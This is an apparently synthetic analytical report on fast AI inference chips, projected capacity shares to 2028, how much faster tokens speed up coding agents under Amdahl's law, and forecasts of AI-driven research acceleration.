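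On 6 August 2026, AMD announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, without giving a price (Scott, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*). The Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports that AMD completed the purchase in November for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. The article doesn't specify whether the conditional payment depends on new products, sales, keeping staff or something else.

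AMD wants to connect Taalas chips to its Instinct GPUs in its Helios racks and let customers program them with ROCm, its GPU software. It has not announced a product, a launch date or which model it would hard-wire. The purchase gives Taalas more engineers and a route to large customers, but it adds no measurable capacity yet.

Etched's one reported delivery, a rack for Jane Street, is too small to affect the total. The table compares the capacity companies have promised with what they had installed by late 2026.

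| Hardware | Announced size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafers for OpenAI | 0.75 GW by 2028 | About 0.03 GW in use (estimate above) |
| OpenAI's option for more wafers | 1.25 GW by 2030 | Not ordered |
| OpenAI's own chips | "Gigawatt scale", no date | First deployment planned by the end of 2026 |
| Nvidia's Groq racks | Not stated | First production racks shipping |
| Etched racks | Not stated | First rack delivered in July |
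| Taalas chips under AMD | None | Test chip and public demonstration |

### The share of inference in 2028

To estimate what share of inference could run on these chips, the sizes in the table have to be compared with the world's total AI data-centre capacity:

share = fast-chip capacity ÷ (total AI capacity × fraction used for inference)

Both numbers in the denominator are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which would pay for about 4 to 5 GW at $8 million to $11 million per MW per year. Anthropic is one of several very large buyers, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. A world total of 50 to 200 GW by the end of 2028 therefore seems plausible, but these are assumptions, not forecasts. The table also assumes that half of the total is used for inference and the rest for training and research.

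| Fast-chip capacity at the end of 2028 | Share if the total is 50 GW | 100 GW | 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 0.75 GW contract with Cerebras | 3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| The same plus 1 GW of OpenAI's own chips | 7% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| The same plus OpenAI's full 1.25 GW option | 12% | 6% | 3% |

The middle row best reflects what the companies have announced so far. It assumes that Cerebras catches up and that OpenAI reaches a full gigawatt within about two years of its first deployment, and both could easily slip. The bottom row is less likely because OpenAI has until 2030 to use its option, and Cerebras has not yet delivered most of the original order. Xie and colleagues also think that whether OpenAI buys more will depend on how good a model it can fit on the wafers.

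Nvidia is the main reason the share could be much higher. Each gigawatt of Groq racks would add between 1 and 4 percentage points. With a total of 100 GW, fast chips would reach 20% of inference only if customers of Nvidia or smaller suppliers installed about 7 GW on top of everything in the bottom row. This isn't impossible by 2028, because Nvidia sells far more AI hardware than Cerebras and can offer the racks to its existing GPU customers, but it has not announced orders on that scale.

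OpenAI's contracts are a check on the Cerebras part of the estimate. Prior notes that the credit-rating company S&P estimated earlier in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion. If that proportion still holds, OpenAI has committed about $332 billion to Oracle, 13 times as much as to Cerebras. Cerebras' share of OpenAI's inference spending could be higher than this suggests, because OpenAI may use much of the Oracle capacity for training, or lower, because OpenAI also buys from other suppliers.

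Chips also differ in how many tokens they produce with the same power, so a chip's share of electricity can differ from its share of tokens. Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at their respective peaks, but by 2028 it will compete with newer GPUs. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPUs have much higher throughput than wafers for the same money, so wafers with 1% of the world's inference power may well produce less than 1% of its tokens. But GPUs can also provide fast modes, so more than a few percent of all inference could run at several hundred tokens per second if customers paid for it. Speeds of thousands of tokens per second on large models would remain limited to a small part of the total.

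### Buildings and power

Feldman blames the delays on land, power connections and construction, not chips. The whole industry faces these problems, but Cerebras has had less time than the large cloud companies to secure sites. Renting expensive capacity reduced its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) by about five percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, according to Webull. CNA mentions opposition to data centres among US voters, and Feldman warned that changes in US policy could make construction harder.

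The wafers' unusual cooling also makes it harder for Cerebras to use buildings that others have prepared. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to need about as much coolant per kilowatt as Nvidia's equipment, which would let Cerebras use standard pumps and pipes. If that works, finding sites should become easier from 2027.

Getting more tokens from each megawatt would also increase capacity. Cerebras' cloud now uses AMD GPUs to process prompts. According to Zacks, Cerebras expects this to increase output per megawatt by up to five times. Cerebras hasn't delivered that gain across its service yet, and the GPUs also need space and power.

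### Wafers and memory

SRAM and hard-wired chips don't need HBM, which is an advantage when memory is scarce and expensive. Feldman says that high prices and long waits for GPUs are pushing customers towards alternatives. But OpenAI's Jalapeño needs the same HBM4 as Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's next GPUs. If memory makers can't supply enough for everyone, making 700,000 Jalapeños may reduce GPU production instead of adding to total capacity.

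Cerebras is still partly exposed to the memory shortage because the cache server that comes with each system uses a lot of ordinary DRAM. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost from $350,000 to $450,000 per system because of higher memory prices. The wafer costs only about $20,000, excluding the extra masks, so the increase is about five times the cost of the wafer.

Avoiding HBM also takes a much larger area of advanced silicon. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights need 19 Cerebras wafers but fit in the HBM of three Blackwell Ultra GPUs. A wafer fits about 60 chips near the maximum size, and each of these GPUs uses two, so 19 wafers could provide the processors for nearly 600 GPUs before allowing for defects. The Cerebras wafers would generate text much faster for each user, but a factory with limited capacity can supply chips for far more users by making GPUs.

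The number of wafers needed for the OpenAI contract alone is manageable. Thirty thousand wafers over three years is about 830 a month, while a large chip factory processes tens of thousands a month. Cerebras expects its manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold during 2026. Specialised parts may be harder to obtain than wafers. Vicor makes the custom modules that deliver power to the wafer, and Xie and colleagues estimate that Vicor supplies almost as much of each system's value as TSMC, which makes the wafer. A problem at either supplier could stop production.

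Hard-wired chips need the least of the scarce inputs. Taalas's HC1 uses an older 6-nanometre process and no HBM. A thousand wafers would yield about 63,000 chips, or 31,500 if half of them failed. At 250 watts each, including their share of the server, those 31,500 chips would draw less than 8 MW and could in theory generate over 500 million tokens per second, but only from a model with 8 billion weights and a short context window. Wafer and electricity supply would not prevent Taalas from producing chips in large numbers, but it would need enough customers for a fixed model to use their capacity.

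### Software

A company that runs its own models on its own chips has an easier software problem than a company that sells chips to others. OpenAI can write programs for the few models it serves and use Codex to help, as it did with Jalapeño. Cloud companies such as Oracle and Microsoft have customers who want many different models, and each model needs work before it runs well on a new kind of chip.

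In the system that Nvidia and Cerebras announced in December, Nvidia's Dynamo software routes each request and moves results between Nvidia's GPUs and Cerebras's wafers. Nvidia gains even when Cerebras generates the tokens, because its GPUs still process the prompts. Some of the growth in fast inference will therefore require more GPUs and compete with other AI services for the same buildings and power.

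## How much faster is software written when tokens arrive faster?

If a model generates tokens ten times faster, the average coding-agent request finishes only about 1.6 times faster, because the agent spends more than half its time running tests, builds and other programs. The gain for a whole software project is probably smaller, since people still decide what to build and review the result. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changed only the token speed and measured how much software programmers produced. The estimates below therefore come from recordings of how agents spend their time and from studies of programmers who adopted AI tools.

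### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the rest. If a share p of the time goes to a part that becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose an agent takes an hour to finish a task and spends 60% of it (36 minutes) generating tokens. The other 24 minutes go to tests, builds and waiting for a person. If generation becomes ten times faster, it takes 3.6 minutes and the whole task takes 27.6 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If generation becomes a hundred times faster, the task takes 24.4 minutes, a speed-up of just under 2.5 times. Faster generation can't raise the speed-up above 2.5 times, because it doesn't shorten the other 24 minutes.

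The first tenfold increase in token speed therefore saves 32 minutes, and the second saves only 3 more. A fast mode at 2.5 times the standard speed would save about 22 minutes, and OpenAI's Ultrafast, at 14 times, would save 33.

### Where a coding agent's time goes

The 60% in this example is invented, but several groups have measured the real share. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. At each step, the model writes a short message that usually ends in a tool call, a request to run a command or to read or edit a file. The developer's computer carries out the request, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. On average, a developer's request led to 11 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. Generation took 41% of that time and tools took 60%, with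 a slight overlap.

Generation takes 41% of the time for an average request, so a tenfold increase in model speed makes the request 1.6 times as fast, and instant generation would make it only 1.7 times as fast. Developers' own time makes up most of a whole session. Even when Zhu and colleagues capped each gap between requests at an hour, human time was 64% of the total, tools 21% and generation 14.5%. Generating tokens ten times faster would shorten such a session by only 13%. Halving it would also require developers to cut their own time by more than half.

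The averages don't show the large difference between short and long requests. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median time spent on tools was only 0.3 seconds. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Faster tokens therefore help most with short requests, when the developer is likely to be waiting, and least with long jobs that run in the background.

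The 41% figure is also imprecise in both directions. Tool time includes the work of sub-agents (copies of the model that do part of the main agent's work), which faster tokens would also speed up. But generation time includes the wait for the first token. For Codex, this wait was about 3.1 seconds per step, after which the model wrote about 61 tokens per second. The median Codex step produced 184 tokens, so it took about 3 seconds of waiting and 3 seconds of writing. Writing ten times faster would not shorten the wait, so the step would be only 1.8 times as fast.

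Other researchers timed agents on benchmark tasks. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench Verified (real bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Marathon (projects that can take hours). In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), local tools took 39% of the time on average across three coding benchmarks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took between 13% and 48%, depending on the tasks and the agent software. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time to start the agent and its isolated environment, which took 31–48% of the total.

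The table applies Amdahl's law to these figures. Where a source gives only the share of time spent on tools, the table counts the rest as model time, which overstates the possible gain.

| Measurement | Share of time spent on the model | Speed-up if the model is 10× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use, whole session (Zhu and colleagues) | 14.5% | 1.15× | 1.17× |
| Real use, one request (Zhu and colleagues) | 41% | 1.6× | 1.7× |
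| Coding tasks including start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Three coding benchmarks (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | 61% | 2.2× | 2.6× |
| SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | 65% | 2.4× | 2.9× |
| Several agents and datasets (*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*) | 52–87% | 1.9–4.6× | 2.1–7.7× |
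| SWE-Marathon, median task (Yu and colleagues) | 88% | 4.8× | 8.3× |

The illustrative 60% is typical of benchmarks but higher than the share in real use. The share also varies widely by task. Within SWE-Marathon, tools took under 4% of the time on one task and 74% on another, so instant tokens could speed up the first 28-fold and the second only 1.4-fold. A model that is slower to begin with also takes up a larger share of the time. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on a single H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which probably raised the model's share.

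The model's share of the running time varies even more in work other than coding. *DynAMO* (2026) describes a system of agents for managing industrial equipment in which the model and its coordination took 91% of the time, although the researchers simulated the tool delays. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), an agent that operated a computer's graphical interface spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop, so faster tokens could make it at most 1.4 times as fast.

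These differences are a reason to test fast chips on whole agent sessions. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark includes delays from tool use, so its results should be a better guide to how long a session takes than the speed of a single answer.

### Shortening the time spent on tools

The upper limits in the table assume that tools don't get faster. Yu and colleagues tried to reduce the time agents spend waiting for tools. While a command is running or the main model is still writing, a small model in their system predicts the next command, and the system runs it in a private copy of the project. Another model predicts what that command will return, so the small model can predict the following command without waiting for the result. If the main model then issues the same command, and the files it depends on haven't changed, the system returns the result immediately. Otherwise it discards the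 result and runs the main model's command normally.

The system accepted about 42% of the guesses and made the agent 1.31 times as fast on SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times as fast on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The faster agent solved the same share of the bugs as the ordinary one, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no wrongly accepted results. But setting up a private copy with its own data takes 3 to 5.5 seconds, longer than the median SWE-bench command, so the method mainly helps with long tests.

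These savings probably wouldn't multiply with the savings from faster tokens. Much of the benefit comes from running a long test while the main model is still writing, and a model that writes ten times faster leaves much less time to do that. Faster tokens could still help by letting the small model guess earlier.

### Codex-Spark

OpenAI encountered the limits of faster token generation when it put its first model on Cerebras' wafers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (12 February 2026) presented a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The smaller model generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, so it would write the median Codex step of 184 tokens in under 0.2 seconds. The 3.1-second wait for the first token would then account for almost the entire step.

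While training Spark, OpenAI found that it also had to speed up the rest of the request process. It kept one connection open between the user's computer and its servers, instead of opening a new one for each request, and rewrote parts of its inference software. These changes cut the overhead of each round trip by 80%, the overhead per token by 30% and the time to the first token by half. If the first token took 3.1 seconds before, halving that time saves about 1.5 seconds per step, while going from 61 to 1,000 tokens per second saves 2.8 seconds. OpenAI said the changes would become the default for all its models, which InfoQ (2026) also reported, so customers on ordinary GPUs benefit too.

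Spark trades some capabilities for speed. It launched with text input only and a context window of 128,000 tokens. About 42% of the Codex steps that Zhu and colleagues recorded started with more context than that. Spark makes small, targeted edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks. Skipping tests removes some of the slowest tool calls, but it leaves the user to find mistakes the tests would have caught.

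OpenAI reports that Spark performs strongly on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a fraction of the time the larger model needs, but doesn't claim that Spark is equally accurate. OpenAI estimated these durations by adding up the time spent writing output, reading the prompt, running tools and sending data over the network.

Lower accuracy can cancel a gain in speed. If a failed attempt has to be repeated, and the user can tell that it failed, then on average

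time to a working result = time per attempt ÷ chance of success

An agent that works 1.6 times as fast completes no more tasks per hour if its success rate falls from 80% to 50%. *DragonCrawl* (2026) reports a tradeoff between speed and reliability in automated tests of mobile apps. Replacing a small model with GPT-4o added half a second to each call, and simple tests took 6 minutes instead of 5. But medium-length tests fell from 16 minutes to 13 because GPT-4o needed fewer retries. On complex tests the small model never succeeded, even after three retries, while GPT-4o passed 89%.

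It's hard to say how well customers received Spark, which OpenAI first offered as a preview, with separate usage limits, to subscribers of its most expensive ChatGPT plan and a few business partners. The clearest signs of demand for speed came from larger models. Ultrafast ran short of capacity, and the SemiAnalysis engineers who chose speed were choosing between two large, capable models. This suggests customers want speed mainly from a model that is already good enough for their work.

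### What happens after the code is written

Amdahl's law applies to companies as well as agents, because someone must review, combine and release the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. By April 2026, it was producing 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

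AI may not have caused the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average increases from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

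Human review did not keep up with total pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automatic AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals would not reveal hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain.

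Data from the same company offer a rough test of whether a shortage of tokens was holding its programmers back. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Part of the spending increase came from developers replacing another tool with Claude Code, but the gap is so large that something other than the supply of tokens must have limited output.

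Other organisations may not have seen the same fall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. In the median comparison, people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use 8.1 percentage points less often than other pull requests, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate was much lower, below 30%, for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

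The evidence on finished software comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

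| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The effect is smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New app releases have increased since mid-2025, though barely on one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The extra apps may be of low quality, or people may be slow to find them.

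They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort such as review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much while human effort stays the same, the later stage's output rises by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. At σ = 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes the maximum gain smaller. With θ at 0.6, a tenfold increase in code raises the next stage's output only 1.36-fold, compared with 2.2-fold under Amdahl's law, and unlimited code would raise it by about the same 1.36-fold.

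Amdahl's law assumes that the time saved on coding goes into doing more of the whole job, whereas their formula holds human effort at the later stages fixed, so most of the extra code waits for a reviewer. That assumption is probably too pessimistic over several years, because companies can move programmers from writing code to reviewing it.

Neither study varied token speed. Over the same period, developers got better models, agents that could work more independently and larger budgets, so the results show what happens when code becomes plentiful but can't separate the effect of speed from that of the other changes. The company in the first study was also unusually favourable to AI. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and their data miss most software that companies write for internal use. Both studies still suggest that, if human review stays as it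 is, faster tokens alone would increase releases much less than the amount of code.

### Could speed change how people work?

These calculations assume that programmers keep working in the same way, only faster. The strongest reason to doubt this is that review is becoming automatic too, and faster inference also speeds up AI reviewers. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, the limit on output disappears at any stage where AI work needs no human check. As people withdraw from more steps, generation accounts for a larger share of the remaining time. In the TraceLab recordings, that share rises from 14.5% to 41% when the time spent waiting for people is left out. But the agents would still have to run tests, so the limits for a single request would still apply.

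Another possibility is that an agent could try many solutions and keep the best one. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time, provided that a test can recognise the right answer. But ten slow copies of a model can make these attempts in parallel, so fast tokens have a real advantage only when each attempt depends on the result of the previous one, such as when a programmer corrects a design after seeing it or an agent follows a chain of clues to a bug. OpenAI plans to combine both approaches in Codex, with a fast model working with the user while slower sub-agents handle longer tasks in the background.

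Speed also makes it practical to generate a small program when someone needs it. A 2,000-token program takes 50 seconds at 40 tokens per second, 13 seconds at 150 (the speed of a GPU fast mode) and 2.7 seconds at 750. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) draws on earlier research on computer use suggesting that people keep their train of thought through delays of about one to two seconds. Finishing the program within two seconds requires at least 1,000 tokens per second, which special chips could make possible but GPU fast modes can't. The program also has to work on the first try, because there is no time for testing and repair.

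Speed might also help programmers concentrate. Xie and colleagues argue that token speed can be the bottleneck to a programmer's "flow state", but their evidence is their own firm's spending. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people read code as a model writes it, participants described switching to other browser tabs or losing focus during delays. But some also complained that they couldn't remember or process code that appeared faster than they could read it, and preferred to read it after it was complete. Alderson says he can't keep up with more than about 100 tokens per second, even by skimming, though this doesn't matter for reasoning that nobody reads.

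There is little measured evidence on how AI tools affect programmers' concentration. *Evolving with AI* (2026) analysed logs from programmers' editing software and found that AI users switched back to it from other windows slightly more often each month, while non-users did so less often. The logged increase could come from waiting for slow answers, but also from checking the answers elsewhere. About as many of the surveyed programmers thought AI had increased their switching as thought it had reduced it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that the effect on flow is not yet well understood.

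Faster AI may not have helped programmers much in early 2025, because they spent little time waiting for it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Screen recordings showed that they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for the AI. Instant answers would have saved only that time, unless the waits also broke their concentration (one programmer spent them on Twitter). Agents have since taken on longer tasks, and the waits have become longer too.

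Programmers now often run several agents at once, so they spend less time waiting. Suppose an agent takes 4.3 minutes per request and the programmer then needs 1.4 minutes to read the result and write the next request. With one agent, each cycle takes 5.7 minutes. An agent that is 1.6 times as fast shortens the cycle to 4.1 minutes, so the programmer gets 1.4 times as much done. With five agents, the programmer is already busy all the time, so faster agents don't increase output. They help only by letting the programmer run fewer agents at once, which leaves fewer conversations to follow.

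An experiment could settle much of this, but the closest one so far did not involve programming. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* describes an experiment that varied the wait for the first token, from two seconds upwards, but not the speed of the text after that. Participants worked on tasks such as brainstorming and improving an email. Fast modes now make a direct test easy, since the same model is available at two speeds. A company could randomly assign its programmers to one speed or the other each week, then count the changes that passed review and stayed in use.

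## Would faster inference speed up AI research?

Faster inference would probably speed up AI research, but mainly in reasoning where each step depends on the last and in reinforcement learning, where generating text often takes about two-thirds of the training time. Some forecasters expect much larger effects from automated researchers that think 30 to 50 times faster than people, but research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster inference doesn't provide. On today's GPUs, running agents at high speed also greatly reduces how many can run in parallel, so a laboratory could easily get less research from the same machines. Hard-wired chips are of little use here because laboratories want their newest model, and its weights can change several times an hour during training.

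### Copies and speed in the forecasts

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the moment when AI can do all of an AI company's research. In its scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking rises 900-fold. The company's computing power stays constant, and only its software improves, meaning its algorithms, its data and everything else that gets better results from the same chips. In simplified form, the model is

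research input = thinking^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

yearly growth of software = constant × research input^λ ÷ software level^β

The exponent α sets how much thinking counts relative to experiments. If α is 0.5, a hundred times more thinking raises the research input only tenfold. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Better software makes more thinking possible on the same chips, which improves the software again.

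Forethought estimates that the 900-fold increase in thinking would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

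Serial speed plays only a small part in this calculation. The scenario specifies the 30-fold speed, which influences the estimate of the initial speed-up, and that estimate relies partly on surveys of researchers. After that, the formulas treat a faster copy and an additional copy alike. Forethought also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress at recent rates would give the company 1,000 times more copies, each considerably more capable but thinking only 4 times faster.

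Speed matters more in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post that compares three imaginary companies. Each can use the same total amount of computing, equal to one H100 GPU running for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
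| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company | The world's 100 best |

The post compares three hypothetical companies. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company and has a year to do research, while SlowCorp has fewer staff and only a week. AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp after AI takes over the research, with 200,000 AI copies that each do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress in a week. If losing that much time and staff slows progress at least tenfold, it argues, gaining as much should speed progress up by a similar factor. Its best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20-fold.

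Most of AutomatedCorp's extra labour comes from speed. To allow for duplicated work, the post effectively raises the growth in staff beyond 4,000 to the power 0.3, so 50 times more workers count as

50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

times more labour, while 50 times more working time counts in full. But not all of the 50 is faster thinking. A factor of 3 comes from working around the clock, which leaves about 17, and part of that comes from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to smaller, faster models.

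The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives speed less weight. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding, and then when it will match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model estimates coding labour by multiplying the computing power assigned to coding by the efficiency of the AI coders. It then takes roughly the square root to allow for duplicated work, so a hundred times more coding labour has the same effect as making the coders ten times faster. The model has no separate input for tokens per second.

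Once coding is fully automated, progress depends mostly on research taste, because better coding helps less and less when a project is short of computing power for experiments. One of the forecasters put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, slightly above the model's 26%. AI Futures has since added measured productivity gains and company revenue as evidence on when coding will become fully automated.

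### Why speed might be worth more than copies

The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks that models of this kind are too optimistic about adding researchers. These models discount parallel work, but they still allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if a company adds enough of it. He gives the example of a robot factory, which can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers work on it, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times in a row.

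He identifies two limits. First, researchers have to divide the work without repeating it, which is hard when they are copies of one model and share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Second, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes advances such as faster chips.

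This is the best argument for serial speed, because a faster researcher doesn't need anyone to divide up the work. It applies only partly to inference chips. They can shorten the reasoning between experiments and the parts of an experiment that generate text, such as testing a finished model, but not an ordinary training run on a fixed set of documents.

### Experiments need computing power

AI laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs of released models took 10%. Faster thinking by AI models wouldn't shorten the wait for experimental results.

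Computing power seems to have been scarce at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its new Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models almost immediately used about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

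Defenders of the faster forecasts reply that more thinking would make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run, choose better experiments and test more ideas on small models. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers estimated that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only about 40%. From this estimate and some further assumptions, the interviewers calculated that the AI researchers Forethought describes would make software progress 21 times faster.

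One commenter on the slow-corporations post argues that the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models limits research, because small experiments stop being informative. The commenter doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. The post's author replies that a company could settle for a training run about a thousand times smaller than the largest possible and run many experiments near that size. This would give up roughly four years of progress, but faster research might make up for it.

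Nobody has settled this by measurement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the main attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers what they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### Tokens per second and the speed of thought

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues against calling models fast thinkers. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a large model needs 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. On these estimates, a chip as powerful as a brain could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second in total. The post argues that total throughput is a more sensible measure than the speed of a single answer.

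But forecasts that depend on serial speed need a different measure:

speed relative to a person = tokens per second ÷ tokens the model needs to match one second of a person's thinking

In a reply under the clock-speed post, its author compares 50 tokens per second with a person typing one word per second and gets a 20-fold advantage, which implies 2.5 tokens for each second of human work. At that rate, Forethought's 30-fold speed would require only 75 tokens per second, which GPU fast modes already provided in 2026. But researchers think much faster than they type, and reasoning models write out many steps that a person skips. If a model needs 25 tokens to match one second of a researcher's thinking, 30-fold speed takes 750 tokens per second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode on special chips. None of the three forecasts above gives the number of tokens needed to match a second of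 human thinking, although whether their scenarios need special chips depends on it.

The number also depends on the quality of the work. The clock-speed post's author points out that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. The example responds to a commenter's claim that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. AI research may go through a similar stage, in which a model matches a good researcher only by reasoning at great length. Fast chips would then be useful earlier than the forecasts assume, because they would make such a model quick enough to use. Gwern similarly argues that speed can partly substitute for intelligence, so an AI no smarter than people could still be formidable if it were much faster.

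Another comment on the clock-speed post proposed a chip with its own circuit for every weight, which Taalas later built for a small model. The commenter calculated that a 175-billion-weight model would need about 300,000 times as much silicon as an H100's multipliers take up, and would run about a million times faster than a brain. The post's author doubted this, partly because signals take time to cross so much silicon. The commenter thought such speed had no value at the time, because a model would make a serious mistake within minutes and build on it. Models in 2026 could work for hours, so the extra speed would be worth more, but laboratories still had to correct them often.

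Research also depends on how fast a model learns. A human researcher who works on a problem for two years gets better at it. A model's weights stay the same between releases, so it has only the skills from its last training and the notes that fit in its context window. A model that writes 200 times faster than a person could run out of useful ideas in days and then wait months for its next version. The usual reply is that an AI able to do all of today's AI research could probably also find better ways for models to learn. This is plausible, but it assumes the missing breakthrough in how models learn. Faster training would help in either case by bringing the next version sooner.

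### Fewer agents or slower agents

On GPUs, a laboratory pays for speed with parallel agents. In the SemiAnalysis example used earlier for the cost of fast tokens, a GPU generates 5,900 tokens per second in total when each user gets 25, and 200 when each gets 260. The number of agents it can serve at one moment is therefore

5,900 ÷ 25 = 236 agents at the slow speed

200 ÷ 260 ≈ 0.77 agents at the fast speed

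A laboratory with 10,000 such GPUs could run 2.4 million slow agents or 7,700 fast ones. Each fast agent is about ten times faster, but there are 300 times fewer of them, so together they write about one-thirtieth as much as the slow agents.

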